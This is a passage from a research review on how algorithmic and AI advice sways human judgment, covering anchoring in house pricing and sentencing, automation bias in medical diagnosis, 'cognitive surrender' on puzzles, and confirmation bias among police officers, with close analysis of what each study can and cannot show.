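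Independent work takes effort even on cases that the AI would have got right. In the theoretical model in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), if a flag warns people in advance about cases that the AI is likely to get wrong, they do better to work independently only on those cases than on all of them. The model assumes that the flag requires no resources, and a real one would miss some of the AI's errors.

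In the model, the value of independent work also depends on how people learned the job. In the main example, following the AI scores 0.80. Working independently scores about 0.85 for people who trained that way, but only 0.78 for people who trained by following the AI. So if a workplace always shows the AI's answer first and later switches to having people answer first, its staff could have less to contribute.

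## How far do algorithmic numbers move prices, forecasts and sentences?

When people see an algorithm's number before making their own estimate, raising or lowering that number usually moves their estimate in the same direction by a fraction of the change. Researchers have measured fractions from under a tenth to about three-quarters, for judgments as different as house prices and a defendant's risk of reoffending. Even a large fraction isn't necessarily a bias when the algorithm's number is informative.

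### Estate agents and asking prices

Research on valuation usually starts from Northcraft and Neale's 1987 experiment, in which the anchor was a seller's asking price rather than an algorithm's estimate. Plous, in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, describes the procedure. Dozens of estate agents in Tucson spent 20 minutes touring one of two houses with a ten-page packet of information, including recent sales nearby. The packets for each house differed only in the asking price. For a house with an official appraisal of $135,000, the agents gave these average figures:

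| Asking price | Agents' appraisal | Lowest offer they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $123,818 |

A $30,000 difference in the asking price moved the appraisals by $14,550, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.49 (using means instead of medians). But nearly all of that movement came between the two lowest prices, and raising the asking price from $129,900 to $149,900 added only about $2,000 to the appraisals. Perhaps agents expect sellers to ask too much, so they learn little from a high price but suspect a problem with the house when the price is low.

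The researchers chose the asking prices, so the differences must come from those prices. Using them may still have been reasonable, since sellers often know things about a house that visitors can't see. The better evidence of bias is that only about one agent in ten listed the asking price among their top three considerations. Most of the others were probably unaware of its influence, though some may have been reluctant to admit it.

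Experience reduced anchoring a little. For the cheaper house, Northcraft and Neale found an anchoring index of 41% among agents and 48% among business students with no background in property. A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, reported larger effects, at 67% for agents and 86% for students.

### Zillow's home values

The property website Zillow publishes an automated valuation, the Zestimate, for about 104 million American homes. Buyers and sellers can both see it directly below the asking price on a listing. Researchers can't learn much about its influence from how closely it matches sale prices, because a good estimate would match them even if nobody looked at it.

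Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, avoided this problem by using three updates to the algorithm in 2019. Each update suddenly changed the Zestimates of most homes, although the homes had not changed. They collected data on about 800,000 properties in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks, and compared what happened to homes whose Zestimates the updates had changed by different amounts.

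A Zestimate 1% higher before listing raised the asking price by 0.73%, or by 0.58% when the analysis covered only the month or so on either side of an update. After listing, a Zestimate 1% higher raised the sale price by 0.08%. The 0.08% figure holds the asking price constant, so it excludes any effect the earlier Zestimate had through the asking price. It is also less certain, because it rests on 1,059 sales and became smaller and weaker without the June update.

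Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, also used an update to the algorithm and found that about 15% of a change in the Zestimate carried over into the sale price. At that rate, a $10,000 increase in a house's Zestimate would raise its sale price by about $1,500.

These studies show that the estimates influence the market, but not that people anchor on them. Zillow put its median error in March 2022 at 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes, which is accurate enough to deserve some weight. People also rely on the Zestimate more when they have less other information. *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, an earlier version of the study by Fu and colleagues, reported that asking prices followed the Zestimate more closely in cities that don't require disclosure of sale prices and in neighbourhoods with more varied housing.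 Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 home sales and, by Fu and colleagues' account, found more reliance where other information was harder to process.

The same pattern would appear whether sellers were responding sensibly to their limited knowledge of local prices or adjusting too little from the Zestimate. Sales records also can't show whether experts are less influenced by the Zestimate, because the asking price usually reflects the views of both an owner and an agent.

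Inaccurate estimates do cause problems. *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market* found that sellers with inflated Zestimates asked too much, later cut their prices by about 2%, and waited three days longer for a sale on average. They were also more likely to withdraw the house. But those who sold got more than owners of similar houses with low Zestimates.

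Even so, Fu and a different group of colleagues concluded in *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* that the tool helps both buyers and sellers overall. Miller reports in *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market* that the team modelled more than 4,000 Pittsburgh listings and estimated gains of 5.4% in buyers' surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) and 4.2% in sellers' profits. Sellers who were more certain of their home's value could wait for a buyer who really wanted the home. However, the model treats the Zestimate as an unbiased signal, so it largely assumes that using the Zestimate is reasonable.

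### Do the estimates feed back on themselves?

Zillow's algorithm learns from prices that its own estimates (Zestimates) have influenced. Fu and colleagues found that a home's Zestimate moved towards the asking price immediately after listing, then towards the sale price as the deal closed. According to Malik and Manzoor, if a house sells for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rise by $2,000 or more. An inflated Zestimate could therefore raise the price of one house, which could then raise the Zestimates of similar homes.

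Whether the error lasts depends on how much of it survives each round. After three rounds, less than half a percent of the original error remains if 15% survives each time, compared with 73% if 90% does.

Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparable homes using the effects they had measured and raised the Zestimates by an average of 20%. Asking and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. Each step passed on only part of the error, and errors in individual homes cancelled out when the algorithm averaged across them. The researchers also compared postcodes where prices were unexpectedly high or low at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and found that the gaps closed within a few months.

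Malik and Manzoor agree that pricing errors in individual homes fade. They worry about the algorithm's confidence instead. Suppose a house would sell for *v* without the algorithm, the algorithm estimates *z*, and a share *r* of the difference carries over into the sale price:

- sale price = *v* + *r*(*z* − *v*)
- measured error = *z* − sale price = (1 − *r*)(*z* − *v*)

If a house worth $500,000 has a Zestimate of $540,000 and *r* is 0.15, it sells for $506,000. The estimate was $40,000 too high, but compared with the sale price it appears only $34,000 too high. In Malik and Manzoor's model, the algorithm then reports a narrower range around its estimates, sellers trust it more, *r* rises, and the measured error shrinks again. If *r* reached 1, every house would sell for its estimate, and the measured error would be zero however wrong the estimates were.

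Some evidence suggests that Zillow's ranges were once too narrow. After a major update in June 2021, the average range widened from 22.7% to 24.7% of a home's value, even though the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. Malik and Manzoor acknowledge that this doesn't confirm their model. The simulation by Fu and colleagues doesn't refute it either, because the simulation keeps people's reliance on the Zestimate constant, while in the model that reliance grows. Researchers could test which is closer to the truth by checking whether prices respond more strongly to algorithm updates now than in 2019.

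### Prices and quantities in competition

A seller who gets a recommended price also has to consider what competitors, who may also get recommendations, will do. The US government has alleged that landlords used rent recommendations from the company RealPage to raise rents together without having to talk to each other.

In *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in two online games with British participants. In the first, 107 people played ten rounds in groups of three that changed every round. Each player set a price between 10 and 100. The player with the lowest price earned that price, and the others earned nothing. Players can gain by undercutting any price above 10, so 10 is the equilibrium, where nobody would do better by changing only their own price.

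Some players got their own recommendation each round, some got one shared by the whole group, and the rest got none. The computer drew the recommendations at random around an average of 55, far above the equilibrium. Players with their own recommendation started about 7 points higher than players with none, who charged about 31, but this difference was significant only on a one-tailed test. Players with a shared recommendation started no higher than players with none.

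Prices in both advised groups then fell by about 2 points a round as people learned that high prices lost. The average price among players without advice stayed at about 33, mainly because a few kept setting very high prices to signal that they wanted to cooperate. So by the later rounds, people with inflated advice were charging less than people with no advice.

The recommendations still acted as a soft ceiling. Players priced above their own recommendation only 3.6% of the time, and above a shared one 2.6% of the time. Low prices alone could explain this, so Rebholz and colleagues shuffled the recommendations between rounds and counted again. The rates rose to 10.8% and 6.1%, whereas shuffling should have made no difference if players had ignored the advice.

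That is good evidence that players took notice of the number, but weaker evidence of anchoring. Players may sensibly stay below the recommendation if they expect competitors to follow theirs, since anyone who charges more will then lose. This reasoning should matter most when everyone sees the same number, yet the ceiling seemed stronger for individual recommendations. Rebholz and colleagues suggest that people may trust personal advice more or feel that it belongs to them.

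In the second game, 129 people chose how much to produce over 25 rounds, in fixed groups of three. The market price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. If a player produces *q* and the other two together produce *R*, the player's profit is:

- *q*(99 − *q* − *R*)

This is highest when *q* = (99 − *R*)/2. If all three players produce the same amount, *R* = 2*q*, so the equilibrium is *q* = 24.75 and each earns about 613 a round. If each produced only 16.5, each would earn about 817, at the expense of the hypothetical customers.

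One algorithm recommended the most profitable response to what the other players had produced in the previous round. A second, biased algorithm recommended 8.25 units less. Players with the biased advice gradually cut production, to about 21 units in the final round according to the fitted trend. Players without advice gradually raised production to about 28 units, and those with individual unbiased advice stayed close to 25. The players with the biased advice also earned the highest profits.

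The advice told them to produce less than was best for them individually, but they earned more because the others in their group got the same kind of advice, so they were not obviously making a mistake. The experiment is useful evidence on collusion, but it can't separate anchoring from profitable cooperation. It also doesn't show whether professionals would respond the same way. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which Airbnb hosts mostly did not accept the platform's price recommendations.

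### Adjusting a sales forecast

Companies that sell many products often have software forecast the demand for each one, and staff then adjust the figures. For *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve it most, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests the forecasters were too optimistic.

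The forecasters who made small, harmful adjustments were probably reacting to noise, or making changes because they felt they ought to contribute something. Anchoring could explain why they stayed close to the software's figure, but it doesn't seem to explain the harm. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 1,000 units and the company sells 1,100. Any upward adjustment of less than 200 reduces the error, so a forecaster who has good information but moves too little still improves the forecast, just by less than they could have. Small adjustments do harm on average only if many of them go the wrong way.

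Large adjustments are more likely to reflect information the software lacked, such as a planned promotion. This may also explain why people in the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues did worse when they could make bigger changes. They had little information that the model lacked, so limiting their changes mostly prevented errors.

Anchoring could still affect the large adjustments. A forecaster who expects a promotion to add 400 units might add only 250 because the software's forecast of 1,000 is on the screen. Company records can't show this, because nobody wrote down what the forecasters would have predicted without the software. A company could test for it by having some staff estimate a promotion's effect before they see the software's forecast. The study also had no beginners to compare with its professional forecasters.

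### Dice and criminal sentences

The clearest evidence that professionals anchor comes from experiments that didn't involve an algorithm. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked legal professionals to sentence a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The researchers wrote the fictitious case with the help of legal experts and supplied the relevant passages of the penal code (Englich, *Blind or Biased?*, 2006).

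One experiment tested practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. Each read that the prosecutor wanted either three or nine months on probation, and that this number was random. They said whether it was too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence. Those who saw the higher number gave longer sentences.

Some of them may not have believed that the number was random. In another experiment, junior lawyers determined the prosecutor's demand themselves by rolling dice that were loaded to always give three or nine. (Experienced judges took part only in the other experiments, although retellings often have them rolling the dice.) The average sentence was about five months after a three and about eight months after a nine, so the difference between the sentences was roughly half the difference between the demands. Yet 79% of the lawyers said that the demand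 was irrelevant to their decision.

As with the wheel, the number should have had no influence. Across several experiments by this group, experienced judges were as easily influenced as junior lawyers, but more certain of their sentences.

The experiments show that legal training doesn't remove the influence of a worthless number, so at least some of a useful number's influence could be anchoring too. They don't establish that half of any number on a judge's screen will carry over into the sentence. The participants were reading about an invented defendant, and they had to compare the demand with their own view before answering, which someone using a risk score may never do.

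### Risk scores and bail

Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo ran a similar test with scores from COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Online workers read short profiles of 40 real defendants, each with a COMPAS score, and gave their own scores. Without telling them, the researchers had lowered every COMPAS score by three points for one group and raised it by three for the other, keeping all scores between 0 and 10.

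The average rating was 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. Vaccaro and Waldo reported an average anchoring index of 57%, but the group averages suggest a lower figure, probably between 35% and 50%. The averages differ by 2.08 points, while the two versions of a score were four to six points apart for all defendants except those already at the maximum.

Since both groups read the same profiles, the scores must have caused the difference. It is less clear that the participants gave the scores too much weight. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, COMPAS was right about 65% of the defendants and people working alone were right about 54%. Participants who thought the software was more accurate than they were had some reason to, and they had no way of knowing that someone had altered its scores.

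In that earlier experiment, with 75 people in each group, accuracy was 54.2% without the COMPAS scores, 51.0% with them and 53.5% when they came with a written warning about the software. None of these differences was significant, so someone who looked only at accuracy might have wrongly concluded that people ignored the scores.

Online workers have less at stake than judges, but higher stakes may make little difference to how people respond to a machine's advice. In a bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, paying participants for correct predictions, or for avoiding one type of error, did not make them more responsive to the advice. Paying them to follow it did. Judges may have a similar incentive if following a recommendation protects them from blame.

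A natural experiment in American bail courts supports this possibility. Judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others, and a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. The likely reason, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, is that judges want to avoid blame, and the algorithm's advice gives them some protection if a person they release is then arrested for a violent crime.

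Randomised trials in real courts should give better answers, but a trial's design can affect how judges respond. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases and none for odd-numbered ones. Analysts usually assume that a score in one case does not affect decisions in the others. Raji and Liu argue that a judge who wants to be consistent might ignore the scores if they appear only half the time.

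In one version of Raji and Liu's model, a judge follows the algorithm's risk scores only after they have appeared in more than a certain share of past cases. If that share is 60%, an experiment that shows the scores in half of all cases will find no effect, even though the same judge would follow them if they appeared every time. In other versions, judges respond less after seeing many high-risk predictions or after learning that the algorithm has made mistakes. Raji and Liu don't recommend how much to trust the scores, but their argument gives researchers a reason to include more than one judge and to vary how often each judge sees a score.

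## When the AI is wrong, do people adjust too little or adopt its answer?

In studies of house prices and prison sentences, participants answer with a number, so researchers can detect a partial shift towards an anchor. Most research on wrong AI advice instead counts wrong decisions, so researchers can't tell a partial shift from outright adoption.

### How a threshold hides the difference

Suppose a hospital treats patients for sepsis when the clinician puts the risk at 50% or more. Without the AI, a clinician would put one patient's risk at 35% and rightly withhold treatment. The AI displays 75%. She treats the patient whether she moves halfway and records 55% or adopts the AI's figure and records 75%, so a record of treatments would show the same mistake in both cases.

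The threshold lies 15 points from her own estimate and the AI's figure lies 40 points away, so any weight of advice above 15/40, or 0.375, takes her across. A less extreme error by the AI would separate the two explanations:

| AI's figure | If she moves halfway | If she adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45%, no treatment | 55%, treatment |
| 75% | 55%, treatment | 75%, treatment |
| 95% | 65%, treatment | 95%, treatment |

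An experimenter who makes the AI badly wrong every time never sees the first row.

Whether a clinician moved halfway to the AI's figure or copied it still matters to the patient after the decision. Suppose a later blood test result is half as common in people with sepsis as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, a clinician who believed 55% should drop to about 38% and stop treatment, while one who believed 75% should drop only to 60% and continue. The two also need different help, because the clinician who moved halfway has probably looked at the patient and needs help weighing what she saw, while the one who copied the figure may first need a reason to look at the patient.

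### Tumour cells and the 25% line

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues closely resembles this example, because the 28 experts gave percentages and the researchers then applied a threshold. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, since direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least that share of tumour cells. Their 7% rate of automation bias therefore measures how often estimates crossed that threshold. It would include both an expert who first said 20%, saw a wrong prediction of 40% and then said 30%, and one who then said 40%.

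In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts moved across the decision threshold to the AI's side, making 38 mistakes and 29 corrections. Their estimates still became more accurate on average with the AI, so a tool can improve average accuracy even when most of the decisions it changes go from right to wrong.

The mean score of 0.51 could mean that experts moved about halfway towards the AI's answer, or it could average cases where they copied the answer with cases where they ignored it. The spread between experts helps a little in telling which. Each expert judged ten images under time pressure and ten without it, and the standard deviation of the experts' average scores was 0.13 in both conditions. It would have been about 0.5 if half of the experts had always copied the AI and half had never done so, so the group was not split that way. But it would have been about 0.16 if every expert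 had tossed a coin on each image to decide whether to copy the AI or repeat their own estimate, which is too close to 0.13 to rule out. Rosbach and colleagues released the participants' answers, so other researchers could settle this by plotting the individual scores.

Time pressure seemed to increase the AI's influence. When the experts had a ten-second countdown, their average score rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and the AI's regression weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Part of this may be an artefact. Hurried readings are less accurate, so two hurried readings of one image differ more, which would raise both measures even if the AI had no extra influence. Nineteen correct judgments were overturned with the countdown and 19 without. The overturned estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases that gap could easily be due to chance.

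The AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts may have been partly able to tell good predictions from bad ones. However, some of this difference would appear even if they ignored the AI, because a fresh reading tends to land near the truth, and so near the more accurate of the two earlier figures.

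Evidence from other numerical tasks leans towards partial movement. Most of the individual plots by Love and colleagues looked like a consistent fractional shift, and in the first criminal-case experiment more people moved to "medium" than adopted the AI's wrong answer. A middle answer makes sense in these tasks, but not in many others.

### Questions with no middle answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which a total of 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. There is no midpoint between answers such as "boar" and "griffin", so participants could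 not show the usual form of insufficient adjustment, in which people move only part of the way from a suggested answer to the right one.

In the first four experiments, participants with AI access chose whether to consult it. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question. Some participants in that experiment also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The answers divided as follows:

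| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI shown, no payment | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, payment | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI shown, payment | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Without payment, the AI's presence led to about 33 fewer "I don't know" responses and 20 fewer right answers per 100 responses. People who would otherwise have said "I don't know" may have had no view to adjust or give up. The drop in right answers is better evidence that the AI displaced people's own judgment.

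Marcoccia and colleagues don't report how many answers matched the AI's, but their materials allow a rough check. For each of the six questions, participants saw one of three stored AI answers, picked at random. Under the study's scoring rules, one of the 18 stored answers (a green turtle) would count as right, and a second (a white football kit with blue trim) might. Someone who copied every answer would score between 6% and 11% on average. Unpaid participants scored 7%, which is what near-universal copying would produce.

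Payment made people more careful. In the two experiments that combined optional advice with payment, paid participants consulted the AI less often, and in the last experiment payment doubled the share of right answers when the AI was present. Payment had no such effect without the AI, so some paid participants seem to have used knowledge that unpaid ones had but didn't use. They still did badly, and under the payment rules the average participant who saw the AI's answers would have lost about 39 cents over six questions, compared with 4 cents for one who didn't see them.

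People were also much surer of these answers. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. When participants were paid for accuracy, the averages were 38 and 74. People who declined to answer presumably reported low confidence, which explains part of the gap. But even if all of them had reported zero, the remaining answers given without AI or payment for accuracy would have averaged only about 36.

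Participants may have been sensibly delegating to a tool they thought was reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't explain their results because the AI was nearly always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing how bad it was on these questions. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, got most of them right. A person with no idea what animal is on the ship may reasonably take a chatbot's word for it when there is no penalty for a mistake. The paid participants are harder to excuse because they should have answered only when they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong, but someone who trusted the AI would have thought so too.

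### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical acceptance of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they tested it with seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

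In the first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people, those without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access raised confidence from 65% to 77%, although the AI was wrong about half the time.

Across all three experiments, the trials in which people consulted the AI and got a wrong answer ended like this:

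- 73.2% gave the AI's answer
- 19.7% rejected it and solved the puzzle
- 7.1% rejected it and gave some other wrong answer

Participants typed their answers, so they could have given a figure between their own and the AI's, but at most 7.1% did. At first glance, this is strong evidence that people adopt the AI's answer.

However, people who gave the AI's wrong answer might have reached it on their own. The AI made the error that people tend to make unaided, and in the first experiment people without the AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the AI's influence. Accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points across all the trials with a wrong AI, and people consulted the AI in about 53% of those trials. If the whole fall came from the consultations, and if people who consulted the AI would otherwise have done as well as anyone else, the AI turned about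 27 of every 100 answers from right to wrong when people consulted it. In that experiment, people who consulted the AI followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time, so most of the answers that matched the AI's were probably mistakes they would have made anyway.

Shaw and Nave classify every wrong answer that matches the AI's as surrender and every successful rejection as "cognitive offloading", in which the person keeps reasoning and uses the AI as an aid. This classification infers how people reasoned from the answers they gave. A participant who works on the bat-and-ball puzzle for two minutes, arrives at the wrong answer of 10 cents and then sees the AI give the same answer would be counted as surrendering, even though they reached that answer on their own.

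The averages also combine people who behaved very differently. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the AI once or never, and whether it was right made no reliable difference to their accuracy. Among the other 315, those with no time limit solved 80% of the puzzles when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. A 30-second limit hardly changed how often people who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers (72% against 75%), whereas the pathologists seemed to be more strongly influenced by AI when hurried.

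In the third experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group. This suggests that many people could have caught the errors but had not tried to, so the mistakes seem to come more from not examining the question than from adjusting too little. But the feedback also showed participants that the AI made mistakes, so they may have rejected more answers because they trusted it less.

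### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. One group got suggestions without errors. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions, in three of the six cases according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The newsletter gives average scores of 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions and 73.3% for the other.

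The 11.6-point gap understates the harm on the three cases with AI errors because it also averages in the three without. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the gap on the others was about 23 points. But the comparison group had good AI advice rather than none, so part of the gap may exist because the other group missed out on that help.

Neither figure shows whether the doctors copied the diagnosis. The main outcome was a composite score for diagnostic reasoning, and a doctor can lose points either by replacing her own diagnosis with the AI's or by listing the AI's first and her own second. Reordering the list this way is the closest a diagnosis comes to partial adjustment. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses fell by 18.3 points, more than the composite score did, as one would expect if some doctors had reordered their lists. But the two measures work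 differently, so this is only weak evidence. Counting how often doctors listed the AI's wrong diagnosis first, lower down or not at all would answer the question directly.

An older result with mammograms has the same gap in it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of correct ratings:

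| Radiologists' experience | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are very large, and experience reduced but did not eliminate them. Experience worked in the same direction among the pathologists, whose scores were about 0.18 lower at more than 15 years' experience than at less than five. But the percentages don't distinguish radiologists who adjusted too little from those who adopted the AI's answer, because BI-RADS has several ordered categories. A radiologist who would have chosen category 2 but settles on 3 after seeing a suggested 4 is wrong, and so is one who copies the 4. The first ten suggestions were also all correct, to make the system credible, so the radiologists had good reason to trust it when it began to fail.

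Doctors may copy less readily outside experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot used before patients saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They regard this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. It is evidence against wholesale copying of text, but the result reveals little about what happens when the chatbot is wrong, because a doctor who copied a sound assessment would often write nearly the same note as she would have without it.

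### When rejecting the answer takes work

People accept some wrong AI answers because correcting them is a nuisance. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them.

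Insufficient adjustment doesn't explain this well. Both groups saw the same table and the same figure from the AI, so any anchoring effect was the same too. The groups differed in the work required after rejecting the figure. Some participants may have looked less carefully because finding an error would mean more work, and others may have noticed the error and let it pass. Anyone who let it pass adopted the AI's answer without believing it, and a measure of final answers would not reveal that.

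The flight-simulator experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 is a classic source on automation bias, but it is a poor source on anchoring because the students could only carry out a wrong directive or not, with no response in between.

### Errors that outlast the advice

In all these studies, the AI's answer was available when people decided. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied what happens once the AI's answer is no longer available. They showed people images of fictitious tissue samples with dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample counted as positive for an invented disease if most of its cells were dark (the other half had the colours reversed). A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly but mislabelled all ten samples with 40% dark cells.

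In the first experiment, 85 students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten samples, compared with 0.69 among 84 students without it. The mistakes were far from evenly spread. If every student with the AI had run the same 22% risk on each sample, the standard deviation would have been about 1.3, but it was 3.17. Some students must have followed the AI on many of the samples while others hardly followed it at all. (The students without the AI also varied more than chance would predict, perhaps because a few had misunderstood the rule.)

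That pattern suggests that a minority of people adopted the AI's answer. But the samples the AI mislabelled were also among the closest to the 50% threshold, where a modest shift in perception would be enough to change the answer. If the AI had also mislabelled samples with 20% dark cells, copying its answer would have produced about as many errors there, while a modest shift in perception would have produced hardly any.

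In the second experiment, the AI was removed after 60 samples and everyone classified another 25 alone. People who had worked with the AI kept making its errors. They no longer had a label to copy or adjust from, so neither explanation directly covers this. They may have learned a different rule. The AI labeled samples with 30% dark cells negative and samples with 40% positive, which is consistent with a dividing line around 35%. A participant who took the labels as expert guidance could have moved the line without misjudging the number of dark cells. Removing an AI tool, or hiding its answer on some cases, may therefore not restore the judgment people would have had without it.

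### What 3% disagreement can't show

Prison officials in Catalonia disagree with the risk-assessment tool RisCanvi about 3% of the time. How much the tool influences them depends on how often they would disagree with it if they assessed inmates without seeing its answer. If they would still disagree about 3% of the time, the tool has changed very little, but if they would disagree 30% of the time, it has eliminated nine out of ten disagreements.

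Even with a figure of 30%, we wouldn't know how they disappeared. Some officials might click "validate" without opening the file. Others might study it, lean towards a lower risk category, and then be swayed by the tool's result just enough to keep its category. Others might believe the tool is wrong but validate its answer to avoid blame, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of the judge.

The prison service could separate these by hiding the result in a random sample of cases and asking officials for a numerical risk as well as a category. It could also ask them privately whether they agree with the assessment they validated. Logs of which parts of the file officials opened would help identify those who never looked, although someone can open a document without taking it in.

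### How much of this supports insufficient adjustment?

Very little of the evidence on commission errors specifically supports insufficient adjustment. The film answers and the emissions figures fit adoption better, either because people had no sensible middle answer or because the effort of correcting an error affected whether they accepted it. The puzzle results also fit adoption better after accounting for the mistakes people would have made alone. The cockpit directives, the mammogram ratings, the physicians' scores and the RisCanvi figures fit either explanation.

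The best evidence that people adjust too little comes from numerical estimates, where they often finish between their own view and the AI's. Some of those estimates probably cross a threshold and become wrong decisions, as may have happened with some of the pathologists' 38 overturned judgments. But nobody has shown what share of commission errors arises this way, and a finding that people followed wrong advice in a yes-or-no task is not evidence that they adjusted too little.

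Researchers could test this fairly cheaply with the sepsis example by having clinicians judge cases alone, then randomly showing them wrong AI figures either just above the treatment threshold or far above it. A figure of 55% should cause about as many wrong treatments as 75% if clinicians adopt the figures, but far fewer if they move only part of the way toward them. The figures would have to be believable, since a clinician who sees 95% for a patient who looks well may stop trusting the system.

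## Do people take AI advice more readily when it agrees with them?

People generally trust AI advice more, and feel surer of their own answer, when the advice matches what they already think. When it contradicts them, they tend to discount it or check it more carefully. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM*, a guide to clinical reasoning and decision-making, calls it confirmation bias when a clinician accepts an AI's output uncritically because it fits her intuition, and rejection bias when she dismisses it without due consideration because it doesn't.

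A doctor who already suspects sepsis can "accept" an AI's diagnosis of sepsis without changing their mind, so acceptance is bound to be higher when the AI agrees. To show that agreement changes how people treat advice, researchers have to measure something other than acceptance, such as trust, confidence or the weight people give to advice at different distances from their own answer.

### The first answer as a rival anchor

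A clinician who has already estimated a 40% risk of sepsis may anchor on her own figure and adjust too little when the AI displays 70%. The symptoms that led her to 40% are also fresh in her mind, so she can easily think of objections to the higher figure. If the AI displays 42%, she has almost nothing to adjust and no reason to look for objections.

The clinician can have a strong rival anchor without preferring advice that agrees with her. If she always moves a quarter of the way towards the AI, she gives 42% and 70% the same weight, and ends up further from the AI in the second case only because she started further away. She shows confirmation bias only if she moves a smaller share of the way when the AI contradicts her.

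### Police officers, psychologists and pathologists

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave 124 Dutch police officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places to go. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place officers would expect. For the robbery, officers would expect the place near the motorway, because cash-machine robbers usually flee in fast cars.

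Across 294 responses, officers' trust averaged about 5.25 out of 7 when the AI recommended the place they expected, and between 4.7 and 5.0 when it recommended the other. A short explanation of the recommendation made no reliable difference. Even trust in the unexpected recommendations averaged above the midpoint of 4, so the paper's claim that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought is too strong.

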